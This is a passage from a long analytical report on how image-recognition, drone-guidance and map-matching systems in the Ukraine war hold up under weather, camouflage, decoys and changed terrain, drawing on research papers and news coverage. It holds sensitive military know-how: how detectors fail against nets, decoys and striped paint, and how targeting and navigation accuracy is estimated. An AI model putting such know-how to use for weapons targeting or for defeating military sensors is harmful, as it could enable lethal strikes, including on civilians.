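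They also stated its main assumption, that the pictures set aside and the pictures in use come from the same distribution. If developers choose T in July, it corrects the program's overconfidence on the kind of pictures they had in July. In the Air Force case, developers could not have used pictures from the first sensor to work out how much correction the second one needed. Confidence also can't fall below 1/K, because the largest of K shares can't be smaller than that. If the program had only two labels, "missile" and "no missile", no temperature could have lowered its confidence to 25%.

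Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested this on satellite and aerial images. For each of four classification tasks, they trained a simple final layer on top of each of 16 image-recognition networks and used 400 clean images to fit the temperature. Then they added artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur at five levels of severity. Average accuracy fell from 84% on clean images to 34% at the middle level of cloud and 15% at the highest. Low accuracy is unavoidable under complete cloud cover, but a useful confidence figure would have fallen with it. Almost every network instead became more overconfident as the images got worse.

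Temperature scaling made almost no difference. At the middle level of cloud, networks trained on satellite or aerial images had an average ECE of 40.0 points before scaling and 40.3 after. For networks trained on ordinary photographs, the average rose from 24.1 to 25.1. On clean images both groups had been within 4 points, so a buyer who tested only on clean images would not have seen the size of the problem or the difference between the groups. Replacing the final layer with a more cautious statistical model roughly halved ECE under heavy cloud. It also tripled ECE on clean images, from about 3.6 to 10.8 points, which an army that expects bad weather might accept.

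Evidence from outside the military is more hopeful. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks with real shifts, such as a new hospital scanner or a new location for wildlife cameras. Averaging several models improved calibration under shift, and so did starting from a large pretrained model. For a single model, adding a few unrelated images, in this case pictures of textures, to the calibration set also helped. These gains often came with worse calibration on familiar images. Averaging helped Lehmann and colleagues only partly, possibly because their five models shared one network and differed only in the final layer.

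Even perfect recalibration does not make a detector find the targets it missed. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes two studies of road scenes in which developers tuned detection thresholds on familiar data and then used them in new conditions. In one, the detector's errors at the chosen threshold were mostly missed objects. In the other, recalibration improved the confidence figures in fog, but the detector still located objects less accurately.

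### Out-of-distribution detection

Another approach is to check whether a picture is familiar before trusting the network's answer. An input unlike anything in the training data is called out-of-distribution. To build a typical detector for such inputs, developers run the training pictures through the network and store its internal features, the long list of numbers it computes for each picture just before the raw scores. For each new picture, the software measures the distance from its features to the nearest stored ones and raises a flag if that distance exceeds a limit. Developers might set the limit so that 5% of familiar pictures are flagged.

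This assumes that unfamiliar pictures produce unusual features. But a network learns features that separate its training labels, and these may not capture what is new about a picture. When Lehmann and colleagues degraded their images, the features of the networks trained on satellite and aerial images changed less than those of the other networks, but their accuracy fell just as much. A distance check on those features might therefore miss a serious loss of accuracy. Lehmann and colleagues still consider internal features a more promising warning signal than confidence, but they did not test whether such a signal could restore calibration.

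The method also treats any unfamiliar picture as a likely mistake. If the model was trained on pictures taken in July, nearly every picture taken in January may differ from the training data by more than the limit allows. The software then flags the launchers that the model recognizes through the snow as well as those it gets wrong, so the analyst has to check everything.

Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, measured how much error detection suffers when it relies on this second assumption. They used everyday images rather than military ones, and tested blur, noise, artistic renderings and naturally difficult examples. They measured how often a randomly chosen correct answer scored better than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would get 50%. For one widely used network, plain softmax confidence got 85.4%. A detector that measures distance to the nearest training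 features got 49.4%, and another based on distance to the average features of each class got 42.3%. Both detectors were designed to find unfamiliar objects and were poor at finding mistakes about familiar ones.

Shin and Kim then built a detector called CANARY to use information that confidence leaves out. Confidence is a single number, so for any given picture it responds to small changes in the network's 768 features along only one direction. CANARY removes the part of the features that mainly separates the classes, since confidence already reflects it. It then measures how far the remainder is from that of correctly classified training pictures of the predicted class, and combines this distance with the confidence score. CANARY matched or beat confidence alone in 382 of 385 combinations of network and shift, and the three exceptions were within random variation.

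The gains were small, however. On the same network the figure rose from 85.4% to 85.5%, and on a weaker one from 83.2% to 84.1%. CANARY also can't detect an error when the picture is typical of the wrong class. If some other object looks exactly like a launcher to the network, CANARY won't flag it.

Armies have little research of their own on detecting unfamiliar inputs. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025), a review, found that the subject had received relatively little attention in remote sensing, which includes satellite and radar imagery. A simpler check may work better for some differences from the training data. Shaya's rule of comparing the recorded viewing angle with the angles in the training library would probably have caught the Air Force failure, because it doesn't depend on the network's analysis of the image.

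### Abstaining or passing the case to a person

With abstention, the software reports an answer only if the answer's confidence score is above a threshold, and otherwise leaves the decision to a person. Developers choose an acceptable error rate, say 5% of reported answers, and find the lowest threshold that achieves it on labeled pictures. They also measure what share of cases the software will leave to people, so that commanders can assign enough analysts. The method assumes that wrong answers score lower than correct ones, that the threshold gives the same error rate in the field, and that someone has the time and evidence to do better than the model.

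A shift can break the first assumption, and then no threshold is good enough. Lehmann and colleagues removed the least confident 10% of answers and measured how much the accuracy of the rest improved. The benefit shrank toward zero as the images got worse, and accuracy fell slightly for a few of the most overconfident networks. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) found a similar decline with artificially degraded photographs. It also tested abstention on cancer slides from a hospital that had supplied no training data.

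Mathematical guarantees exist for the second assumption, but only under certain conditions. *Certify or Refuse* (2026) describes a procedure that either certifies a limit on the error rate among accepted answers or declines to. The procedure requires that the correct label for a given picture stays the same, and that no kind of picture is more than B times as common in the field as in the labeled data. If snow appears in 4% of the labeled pictures and 80% of the field pictures, B must be at least 20. If the labeled pictures contain no snow, no value of B is large enough. The Air Force program appears to have had this problem, with no views from above in its labeled pictures.

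The third assumption is that there will be enough staff to review the boxes a system passes on. If it passes on 10% of 1,000 boxes and an analyst needs half a minute for each, the review takes 50 minutes. If unfamiliar terrain raises the share to 60%, the review takes five hours, and the staff will be tempted to lower the threshold or approve boxes without looking closely. Review staff can also be cut. Air Force Times relays a Politico report that the Pentagon reduced US Central Command's civilian casualty assessment team from ten people to one, shortly before it ordered Maven to be extended to all the services. That team assesses harm to civilians and does not check boxes, but the cut shows that planners can't take human review for granted.

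### The MDS-A experiment

Few public experiments test such safeguards on aerial detection, where the software has to find objects as well as name them. Ngu, Taparia and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Distribution Shift*, created one called MDS-A, with funding from DARPA (the Pentagon's research agency) and the US Army. They simulated aerial photographs of a city and labeled pedestrians, vehicles, buildings under "construction", and "nature". They made six training sets of 1,000 images each, one with clear weather and the others each dominated by dust, fog, falling maple leaves, rain or snow. They trained a separate detector on each set, then tested all six on three more sets of 1,000 images that mixed several kinds of weather.

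The detectors had a precision of 73% to 76% and a recall of 62% to 70% on new images of the weather each had been trained on. All of them did worse in mixed weather, and the clear-weather detector did worst. In the hardest test its recall was 14%, compared with 25% or 26% for the other five, so training on almost any bad weather evidently helped.

The researchers then added error-detection rules that software had learned from each detector's training data. One rule, for example, requires the inside of a box to be green, and another forbids pedestrians and vehicles from overlapping. When a rule finds a likely error, the system discards the detection, which amounts to abstaining without calling an analyst. The table shows the effect on two of the detectors.

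| Training weather | Mixed-weather test | Precision without and with rules | Recall without and with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 1 | 35% → 62% | 27% → 25% |
| Clear | 2 | 16% → 54% | 14% → 13% |
| Clear | 3 | 50% → 65% | 35% → 30% |
| Snow | 1 | 59% → 61% | 55% → 50% |
| Snow | 2 | 44% → 47% | 26% → 25% |
| Snow | 3 | 63% → 65% | 52% → 49% |

The test in the second row contained 12,466 objects. If the percentages apply to all of them together, the rules cut false reports from roughly 9,200 to 1,400 and lost only about 120 correct ones. That is a large improvement, but the detector had already missed six objects out of seven, and rules that only discard detections can't recover any of them. The rules helped the dust detector about as little as the snow detector, and they changed nothing for maple leaves, rain and fog.

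Using several detectors together can recover some of the missed objects, because one may detect what another misses. *Consistency-based Abductive Reasoning over Perceptual Errors of Multiple Pre-trained Models* (Leiva, Ngu and colleagues, 2025) expanded the experiment to 15 mixed-weather tests and combined all six detectors. The software keeps as many detections as it can while limiting how often the detectors contradict each other about the same object. On average, this raised F1, a combined measure of precision and recall, by about 13.6% relative to the best single detector. In the most severe test, F1 rose from 0.18 to 0.21.

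Leiva, Ma and colleagues' *Adversarially Robust Abductive Fusion of Pre-trained Transformer-based Perception Models* (2026), a follow-up with newer detectors, replaced the handwritten ideas behind the rules with a learned check on each detector's internal features. When this check flagged an error, it was right 74% of the time, but it caught only 19% of the errors. The combined system reached an average F1 of about 0.64, compared with 0.55 for the best single detector. A simple vote among the six detectors did just as well, except when the researchers simulated an enemy tampering with the detectors' answers. Before scoring, the researchers removed every detection that matched no real object, which an army can't do in the field because it doesn't know which objects are really there.

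## Camouflage, decoys and damage: scenes changed by the war

Unlike the weather, an enemy can change a scene specifically to defeat a detector. He can learn which changes work without seeing the software, by watching which vehicles the drones hit and which they pass over. Fighting also changes scenes unintentionally, by burning trucks, knocking down buildings and stripping trees. Few civilian users of image recognition face either problem.

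### Which error each change causes

Nets, foliage and smoke mostly cause a model to miss targets, because they cover part of a vehicle or make it resemble its surroundings. This is a covariate shift, meaning that the vehicle's appearance changes while its correct label stays the same. In principle, a model can learn to handle it by training on pictures of vehicles under nets.

Decoys cause false alarms that more training may not fix. If a plywood howitzer looks identical to a real one on camera, either label could be correct for the same picture, as with the captured tanks. An analyst then needs other evidence, such as heat or movement, but decoy makers can imitate that too. Suciu (2025), in *Война муляжей и мистификаций*, writes that some dummy tanks can now drive themselves and give off realistic heat. He also cites a BBC report that, for some types of weapon, more than half of those deployed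 in Ukraine are dummies.

A large share of decoys limits a detector's precision. Suppose an area holds 100 howitzers and 100 dummies, and a detector finds 90% of both. Even with no other false alarms, its precision is 50%. If the crews then put nets over the real guns and leave the dummies in the open, recall on the real guns might fall to 45%. The detector would then report 45 guns and 90 dummies, and its precision would drop to 33%. Raising the detection threshold doesn't fix this, because it discards the hidden guns before the dummies.

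Structures added to a vehicle can cause a detector to miss or mislabel it. Lrytas' *Kariniai sunkvežimiai virsta „zebrais“* (2026), a Lithuanian article based on reporting by The Telegraph, describes tanks under hangar-shaped shells of corrugated metal and vehicles covered in branching metal rods. Crews add these mainly to keep exploding drones at a distance, but the additions also change the outline that a detector has learned. RFE/RL's *Zebra Trucks* reports that Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that many vision models had difficulty recognizing a plane with tires on its wings.

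Battle damage can cause both missed targets and false alarms. A tank that has lost its side panels but can still fire may no longer look like the tanks in the training pictures, so the model misses it. Maven's early models had this problem in Ukraine. A burned-out tank may still look enough like a working one to attract another drone. The military analyst Oleksii Hetman explains in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* that a drone's software doesn't understand the situation as an operator does. An operator who watched the tank burn an hour ago knows it has been destroyed, even if the picture doesn't show that.

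### A test with partly hidden vehicles

Field reports rarely record how much of a target was visible. In *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (2025), van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues at TNO, a Dutch research organization, controlled visibility by covering parts of photographs with gray. They collected about 50 public photographs of each of 18 types of military vehicle, including the T-72 tank and the Boxer troop carrier, and kept about 30 of each for testing.

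CLIP is an early vision-language model that scores how well a picture fits a phrase instead of writing an answer. It turns both into lists of numbers, and its training on captioned pictures from the internet makes the lists similar when the picture and phrase match. To name a vehicle, the software compares the picture with all 18 names and picks the closest. This is called zero-shot classification because the model needs no labeled pictures of those vehicles, which makes it attractive to an army that has few.

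The researchers used five kinds of cover. One slid across the picture from the left, one consisted of six vertical bars, and one blanked out random squares of a grid. The other two imitated rain with thin streaks and snow with tiny dots. They increased each from 0% to 100% of the picture in steps of 5%, and measured the decline with the normalized area under the curve (NAUC). If A₀ is accuracy on clean pictures and A₁ to A₂₀ are the accuracies at each further step, then

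NAUC = [Σ (A_i + A_{i+1}) / 2] / (20 × A₀), summed over i = 0 to 19

This score is a model's average accuracy over all levels of cover, divided by its accuracy on clean pictures. A model whose accuracy never fell as cover increased would score 100%, but no model can, because accuracy on a completely gray picture is no better than chance.

Scattered cover reduced accuracy far more than solid cover. PE-Core-L, one of the better models, correctly identified 81% of vehicles in clean pictures. With 80% of the picture covered, it identified about 59% under bars but only about 21% under rain. Its NAUC was 81% for bars, 79% for the sliding cover and 77% for the grid, compared with 62% for rain and 60% for snow. Heat maps of another model suggested a reason. Under solid cover, the model kept responding to the visible part of the vehicle, while under streaks its response drifted into the background.

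These percentages are shares of the whole picture, not of the vehicle. A cover that slides in from the left may hide a quarter of the picture before it reaches the vehicle, which makes the model seem better at handling cover than it is. That can't fully explain the results, since evenly spaced bars hide both the vehicle and the background and did little harm.

The table shows how several models performed in snow. The last column is the product of the first two and gives the average accuracy over all levels of snow.

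| Model and training | Accuracy, clean pictures | NAUC, snow | Average accuracy, snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP, convolutional network | 34.8% | 38.2% | 13% |
| Original CLIP, transformer | 34.8% | 60.0% | 21% |
| CLIPA-L, zero-shot | 55.6% | 54.0% | 30% |
| CLIPA-L, only the final layer trained | 84.0% | 36.0% | 30% |
| CLIPA-L, all layers trained | 93.3% | 44.5% | 42% |
| PE-Core-L, zero-shot | 81.0% | 60.4% | 49% |
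| PE-Core-G, zero-shot | 88.5% | 71.4% | 63% |

The first two models are about the same size and did equally well on clean pictures, but the transformer did much better on pictures with dots. A convolutional network starts by analyzing small neighborhoods of the picture, and dots spoil nearly all of them. A transformer compares patches across the whole picture from the start, so it can rely more on the patches that remain clear.

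The researchers also trained CLIPA-L on 16 pictures of each vehicle type, with mixed results. Adjusting only the final layer raised accuracy on clean pictures by 28 points but lowered it from 49% to 43% when snow covered 30% of the picture. When they adjusted all the layers, the model was at least as accurate as the original at every level of snow. Its NAUC still fell, but mainly because that measure divides by accuracy on clean pictures, which was much higher after training.

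PE-Core-G did best when the models had no pictures of these vehicles to learn from, thanks to its size and to better general training with more heavily altered images. With 1.9 billion weights, it is also much larger than the models that Ukrainian companies train for cheap chips on drones.

Van Woerden and colleagues ran each test once, with artificial gray cover. A real net is roughly the color of the field behind it and covers only the vehicle. It is also unclear which of the test covers a real net most resembles. The researchers meant the bars and the grid, which the models handled well, to represent vegetation, but a fine net breaks up a vehicle more like the dots do. Every picture contained a vehicle, so the test did not measure whether a model would find one in a wood or how often a decoy would fool it.

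### How last-stage guidance follows a target

Many drones in Ukraine leave the hardest part of recognition to the pilot and guide themselves only when they are close to the target. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published in March 2025, describes a module by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law that consists of a camera and a small computer and costs $50 to $100. The pilot flies toward the target by video, finds a truck in an enlarged part of the picture and flips a switch. One algorithm then follows the truck from frame to frame while another steers the drone, turning left if the truck drifts left in the picture. A neural network keeps refining the truck's outline. The drone can continue when jamming cuts the radio link.

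Software can follow a truck more easily than it can recognize one. It searches for the truck as it appeared a fraction of a second earlier, in the same light and under the same snow, so it depends much less on old training pictures. Once a person has picked out the truck, even an unfamiliar paint scheme need not cause trouble.

The lock can still fail if smoke or trees hide the target for too long, if the target turns and shows a side that looks different, or if something nearby matches better than the target does. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet drone locked onto an armored vehicle, then swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris.

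The farther away a target is, the fewer pixels it fills. At 500 meters, a camera with a 90-degree field of view covers a strip 1,000 meters wide. If its picture is 640 pixels across, a truck 7 meters long spans between four and five pixels. At 100 meters, the truck spans about 22. A programmer with Ukraine's National Guard told Euromaidan Press, in *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, that reliability drops quickly when a target is only a few pixels in size.

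Differences between cameras may explain why reports of recognition range disagree. In March 2025, CSIS reported that recognition worked at an average of 1 kilometer in combat. In May, a Ukrainian manufacturer quoted by the Institute for the Study of War said that the cameras on small attack drones could not recognize targets at 500 meters, and called the technology "raw". With a 30-degree lens and an image 1,920 pixels wide, a truck would span about 25 pixels at 1 kilometer, so the two reports could both be right about different cameras. However, a better camera raises the price of a drone that usually flies only once.

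### How well the drones work

The claim that last-stage guidance raises hit rates several-fold, from 10–20% under manual control to 70–80%, comes from the same CSIS research. The author, Kateryna Bondar, is a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, according to Breaking Defense (2025), and drew on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. The rates are therefore estimates by people who use or sell the drones, reported without a count of flights or a comparison on similar targets.

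The gain depends on the pilot's skill. CSIS gives highly skilled pilots a success rate of 30 to 50% without help, so guidance would improve their results by less than three times. It also reports that units need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. If each drone hits with probability p, a unit needs 1/p drones on average for the first hit, which is between five and ten at the old rate and fewer than 1.5 at the new one. The reported drone counts are therefore roughly consistent with the success rates, but both may well come from a single estimate. A hit also doesn't always knock out the tank, because the guidance usually gets the drone to the tank but can't reliably pick out its weakest point.

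Even if the true gain is half as large, it would be hard to say this technology fails in the field, and its spread since then also suggests that it works. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War wrote that neither side was yet using AI drones at scale. By July 2026 Trench Art, a publication that covers the war, was describing last-stage guidance as widespread, first on short-range drones and then on longer-range ones. УНІАН's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором* relays comments to Business Insider by Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who now analyzes combat experience for a Ukrainian drone regiment. He called the target lock very useful but added that every system in use still depended heavily on people.

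Reports on automatic recognition, where software must find the target itself, are less favorable. In March 2026 Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged. He cited no trial or count to support the figure, but he sells such drones and so has little reason to understate their abilities. He thought automatic targeting worked well in large offensives, where vehicles move in the open.

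Matviyuk's figure is for finding targets and the 70 to 80% is for hitting them, so the two are compatible. If software finds 45% of targets without a pilot and guidance hits 75% of those, the attack succeeds against about 34% of the targets present. A pilot who can find the other 55% would help such a unit more than better guidance would.

Accounts differ on whether AI or human pilots are better at spotting targets. An officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces told Euromaidan Press that in battlefield tests AI-assisted drones regularly missed targets that sharp-eyed pilots spotted, even though the models had trained on plenty of footage of Russian tanks. But a user quoted in Martyshchenko's *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»* (2026) said the AI could see a target a kilometer away that a person might not see at all. Software is probably better at noticing a small but ordinary truck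 in a wide picture, while people are probably better at recognizing a vehicle disguised as a bush.

The German company Lancelot Systems told Euromaidan Press that its model identifies Russian targets with more than 80% certainty. In the demonstration, percentages appeared above each vehicle and fell with distance, which suggests they were confidence scores and not a measure of accuracy.

Smoke, dust, damaged equipment and odd angles can make even a well-trained model misclassify a target, according to a warning carried by RBC-Ukraine in October 2026. The outlet also repeated a figure that Ukraine's defense ministry had announced in August, that its forces were using more than 70 systems with AI and computer vision to strike targets. That figure counts types of product, some of which only steer or navigate. UNN's *More than 70 artificial intelligence systems help the Defense Forces strike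 targets* covered the August announcement, which also said that over 200 Ukrainian companies were making AI drones.

Results on the ground are easier to verify than hit rates. Lrytas reports that the monitoring group Tochnyi identified 130 strikes on Russian supply vehicles in May 2026, and that medium-range attacks had quadrupled since February. Much of the damage came from the Hornet, an American-made drone that can suggest targets to its operator. In November the director of the CIA named AI-equipped strike drones as one of the main causes of Russia's heavy losses, according to a Bloomberg report cited in ТСН's *Россияне начали выставлять манекены вместо военных*. These reports give good reason to think the drones matter militarily, but they don't show how many drones missed, or how much the software contributed compared with the pilots, the satellite links and the number of drones.

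### Retraining against an enemy who changes

Developers can retrain a model on the enemy's latest disguise, but the benefit lasts only until the next one. Suppose the enemy changes the look of his vehicles every C days, and developers need R days to collect pictures, retrain the model and load it onto the drones. As long as R is no greater than C, the model is out of date for a share R/C of the time, and

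average recall = fresh recall − (fresh recall − stale recall) × R / C

In an invented example, a model finds 80% of vehicles when it has been updated for the enemy's current disguise and 40% when it hasn't, and each update takes 14 days. If the enemy changes disguise every 56 days, the model finds 70% of vehicles on average. If the enemy changes every 28 days, the average falls to 60%. At 14 days or less it stays at 40%, because the enemy has changed disguise again by the time each update arrives.

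The real contest is less one-sided. Old disguises stay in the training data, so the enemy can't simply go back to them. Repainting thousands of trucks takes time, and a driver whose truck survives doesn't know whether the paint saved him. Ukraine also has unusually good means of keeping R short. Fakti.bg's *Modern warfare! The Ukrainian army seeks to use drones*, which draws on Business Insider, reports that developers can train on a constantly updated set of 5 million battlefield images. Small models also help because developers can retrain them quickly.

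Collecting more footage still leaves a gap in the training data, because people can label a tank in a picture only if they have found it. The most effective camouflage therefore appears in the fewest labelled pictures. A model tested on the same footage will seem more accurate than it is, because the test also leaves out the tanks that nobody found.

Russia's striped trucks show how hard it is to judge a single countermeasure. In June 2026, photographs showed military trucks painted in bold black and white stripes, apparently in response to the Hornet. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas, told RFE/RL that the paint makes the trucks unlike anything in the classifier's training images. He expected the effect to be brief. Developers would need thousands of pictures of striped trucks to retrain the classifier, after which the Russians could change the pattern. Photographs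 of a truck with a swirling pattern soon followed.

Ukrainian analysts cited in УНИАН's *Камуфляж "под зебру" может обмануть украинские дроны* thought the stripes nearly pointless. They said navies painted ships this way in the First World War to confuse optical rangefinders, and machine vision works on entirely different principles. That is a sound objection to the historical parallel, but it doesn't address Humphreys's argument, which rests on the training images. Lrytas quotes a stronger objection from the Ukrainian outlet Defence Express, that a human operator makes the decision and, with a thermal camera, might not even notice the paint. The stripes could therefore help a truck escape the software's first search without helping it once a person is looking.

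There is just as little evidence about dummies. In November Russian troops began placing uniformed mannequins beside mock machine guns along supply roads, probably to divert the Hornet's successor. UNN's *Russians have begun placing soldier mannequins in the temporarily occupied territories* notes that no reliable data exist on whether this works. A former soldier who fought at Pokrovsk and now runs a decoy company argues in War on the Rocks' *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* that armies should aim deception at the enemy's whole automated chain of sensors and classifiers. He acknowledges that he is proposing the effect on classifiers and has not observed it.

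Developers could try to escape the cycle by making a model more tolerant, so that it recognizes a truck in any paint and under any structure. This would cause more false alarms, and on these roads some would involve civilians. Geert De Cubber, a robotics specialist at Belgium's military academy, told RFE/RL that a model trained on military buses should not label school buses as military. Ukraine's defense technology agency, Brave1, maintains that a human authorizes every strike, so a person could still catch such a mistake.

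On July 6, 2026, a Russian Molniya drone hit a gas station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three people, and an analysis of the wreckage showed that the drone had chosen its own target, according to LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026). It is hard to tell from the wreckage whether the software mistook the gas station for something else or had been instructed to look for one.

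## Matching camera images to stored maps for navigation

In UA.News' *Russia has equipped the Geran-4 and Geran-5 with electronic warfare-resistant navigation systems*, Serhii Beskrestnov, who advises Ukraine's president on defense technology, says that several Russian drones, including the Molniya, V2U and Lancet, can navigate by comparing the ground below with stored pictures. He says Russia has begun to use this method, called map matching, on its long-range Geran-4 and Geran-5 attack drones. Map matching can fail because of scene mismatch if the ground has changed since the pictures were taken.

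### Why drones need a substitute for satellites

A satellite navigation receiver works out its position from the radio signals of satellites about 20,000 kilometers away. The signals arrive very faint, so a transmitter on the ground can drown them out (jamming) or imitate them (spoofing). Russia jams satellite navigation around its most valuable sites, according to Fakti.bg's *Technological revolution in drone warfare!*, a summary of a New York Times Magazine article. Near the front, Russian forces have used powerful jammers that cover a wide area. They have also fired small jammers toward the enemy in artillery shells, which work until their batteries run out. Infostart's *Elképesztő új technológiával cselezik ki az ukránok az oroszokat* (2024) describes both kinds, drawing on The Economist.

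A drone or missile without satellite navigation can use inertial navigation instead. Sensors measure its acceleration and rotation, and software adds up the measurements to estimate how far it has moved, but the errors add up too. A constant error e in the measured acceleration produces a position error of about ½ × e × t² after time t, so an error of only 1 millimeter per second squared puts the estimate off by about 180 meters after ten minutes. Adevărul's *Fără GPS, dar tot ajung la țintă* reports that, according to Beskrestnov, Russia fits optical or radar seekers to the Iskander missiles it fires at bridges because inertial guidance alone isn't accurate to within a meter or so under jamming.

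Map matching periodically corrects the drift and can be inexpensive. One Ukrainian module that Infostart describes cost €200 to €500, compared the camera's view with a stored picture once a minute and kept a drone within about 50 meters of its route. That was accurate enough for reconnaissance but not for a precise strike. Another cost about €1,500 and had gyroscopes and accelerometers, so it drifted more slowly and needed a comparison only about every 20 minutes. Since the summer of 2025, Ukrainian drones that attack targets deep inside Russia have carried modules from the American company Vermeer, which compare camera images with a three-dimensional map. The company told the magazine of several confirmed hits but gave no specific examples.

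### How Tomahawk compares pictures

The best-documented system of this kind, the Digital Scene Matching Area Correlator (DSMAC) on the US Navy's Tomahawk cruise missile, is much older. Irani and Christ, who both worked on it at Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory, describe it in *Image Processing for Tomahawk Scene Matching* (1994).

Weeks or months before a flight, planners choose a scene on the missile's route and obtain a reconnaissance picture of it. Software converts the picture to a view from straight above and lowers its resolution. It then makes each point white if it is brighter than the average around it and black if it is darker. The missile carries only the resulting black-and-white map.

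The engineers had good reasons to discard so much detail. A pale roof stays brighter than the road beside it even when clouds darken the whole scene, and fine details rarely help because they change over time. Computing power was also scarce. The number of calculations needed to compare two images grows with the fourth power of their resolution, so doubling the resolution requires sixteen times as many.

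As the missile passes over the scene, its video camera takes a rapid series of frames, lit by a strobe at night. The onboard computer converts each frame to black and white in the same way, lays it over the map at every possible position and counts the points that agree. The position with the highest count, called the correlation peak, is the best guess at where the frame belongs.

Some position always has the highest count, even if the map is useless, so DSMAC checks the frames against each other. The missile's inertial sensors are accurate enough over a second or two to predict how far apart the peaks of successive frames should be. Block II takes three frames in a row and accepts a position only if at least two of the peaks fit the prediction. Otherwise it makes no correction. The later Block IIA shifts each frame's grid of counts to cancel the missile's movement, adds the grids together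 and then looks for a peak. It can find the right position even if no single frame shows it.

### A worked example

Suppose that a frame has 1,000 independent cells and could belong at any of 10,000 positions on the map (all numbers here are invented). At a wrong position, each cell agrees with the map by chance half the time, so the average agreement is 50%. The standard deviation, a measure of the random variation around that average, is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000), or about 1.6 percentage points. If a share p of the cells agrees at the true position and the computer adds up k frames, the true position stands above chance by

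z = 2 × (p − 0.5) × √(1,000 × k)

standard deviations. With one frame and 60% agreement, z is 6.3. The luckiest of the 10,000 wrong positions will reach about 3.9, so the true position wins about 99% of the time.

Suppose that snow or shelling scrambles 60% of the cells, so that they match the map only by chance. Agreement at the true position falls to 54%, and z falls to 2.5. The highest peak is then at the true position only about one time in ten.

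Adding up four frames raises z to about 5.1, and the true position then gets the highest score almost nine times in ten. This works because the true matches line up after the shift, while the false ones are scattered. Voting works much less well when the match is this poor. If each frame is right 10% of the time, at least two out of three are right only about 3% of the time, whereas adding up the same three frames finds the true position about 70% of the time. Voting seldom produces a wrong answer, though, because two false peaks would have to lie the right distance apart by chance.

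A single field or roof covers many cells, so real cells aren't independent and a real missile needs a larger margin than this one.

### Why planners forecast when a map will fail

In the example, a loss of six percentage points in agreement turned a nearly certain match into a probable failure. Near that limit, a small further loss can make DSMAC fail, and the map can't be replaced in flight. Planners therefore estimate in advance how much agreement a scene will lose and under what conditions the map will still work.

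An analyst measures how much of the reconnaissance picture consists of things that will change. Shadows move during the day and disappear at night or under cloud, and trees lose their leaves. At planned intervals, analysts compare a new picture with the one used to make the map, and make a new map if too much has changed. Irani and Christ show such a comparison for a city district with many trees, where the map made from summer pictures was unlikely to match reliably in winter.

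Shadows can cause a less obvious error. When they move from one side of the buildings to the other, the correlation peak tends to move with them. Comparing frames might not reveal the error, because the peak would move by about the same amount in every frame.

The forecasts also had errors. For one scene, the planning model predicted that differences in scale, rotation and position would reduce agreement by 2% on average, but in test flights they reduced it by 8%. The model appears to have overstated the loss from electronic noise, which partly offset this error. Even so, the planners had specialists, software and recent reconnaissance for every scene, which the operator of a cheap drone usually lacks.

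### Learned matching and the AnyVisLoc benchmark

Tomahawk's camera points straight down at places that analysts picked for it. A small drone often flies low and looks forward at an angle, so its picture may have little in common with a map made from above. Developers now train neural networks to recognize the same place in both. In a typical system, one network picks out the few map tiles that look most like the drone's picture, and another finds matching points in the picture and the tiles. Software then looks up the height of each point and calculates where the camera must have been for the points to appear where they do in the picture.

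Ye, Teng and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the best way for UAV visual localization*, tested dozens of combinations of such methods on the AnyVisLoc dataset. It contains 18,000 images taken by seven drone models over 15 Chinese cities, from heights of 30 to 300 meters. In a preliminary test, the best neural network ranked the right map tile first for 62.4% of the images, compared with 0.3% for a traditional correlation method distantly related to Tomahawk's.

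The researchers ran the best combination on the whole collection with two kinds of map. They made the aerial maps from the drones' own survey photographs and took the satellite maps from older Google Earth images.

| Map | Within 5 m | Within 10 m | Within 20 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aerial | 74.1% | 87.7% | 94.2% |
| Satellite | 18.5% | 38.7% | 58.5% |

The satellite images were older than the aerial ones, less sharp, and came from a different kind of camera. Their height data had one value every 30 meters instead of about every meter. Ye and colleagues changed all of this at once, so the table can't show how much of the 56-point fall was due to the map's age.

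Results also got worse as the camera tilted away from straight down. Errors in the drone's estimates of its heading, tilt and altitude did less harm. The software uses the drone's compass heading to orient the map. Random heading errors of about 10 degrees lowered accuracy within 5 meters from 74.6% to 72.7%, and errors of about 60 degrees lowered it to 48.9%. Errors in the camera's tilt, which the researchers tested up to 30 degrees, did slightly more harm than heading errors of the same size, while errors in altitude had little effect. A drone with a mediocre compass should therefore still locate itself well if its map is good.

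Whether 74.1% is good enough depends on the task. A drone that only needs to get near its target before a pilot or last-stage guidance takes over can tolerate an error of 20 meters or more. Speed may be a bigger obstacle. The most accurate matching method needed about two-thirds of a second per frame on a powerful desktop graphics card. A method six times as fast placed 63% of the images in the preliminary test within 5 meters, compared with 74% for the most accurate one.

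*DECO*, by members of the same team (Ye, Teng and colleagues, 2026), examines slanted views more closely. A low-flying drone's camera captures many walls, which barely appear on a map made from above, so a network may pick dozens of distinctive points on a facade that have no counterpart on the map. The DECO software estimates which way each surface faces and gives priority to points on roofs and ground. In the hardest of four city scenes, this raised the share of images placed within 3 meters from 48% to 59%.

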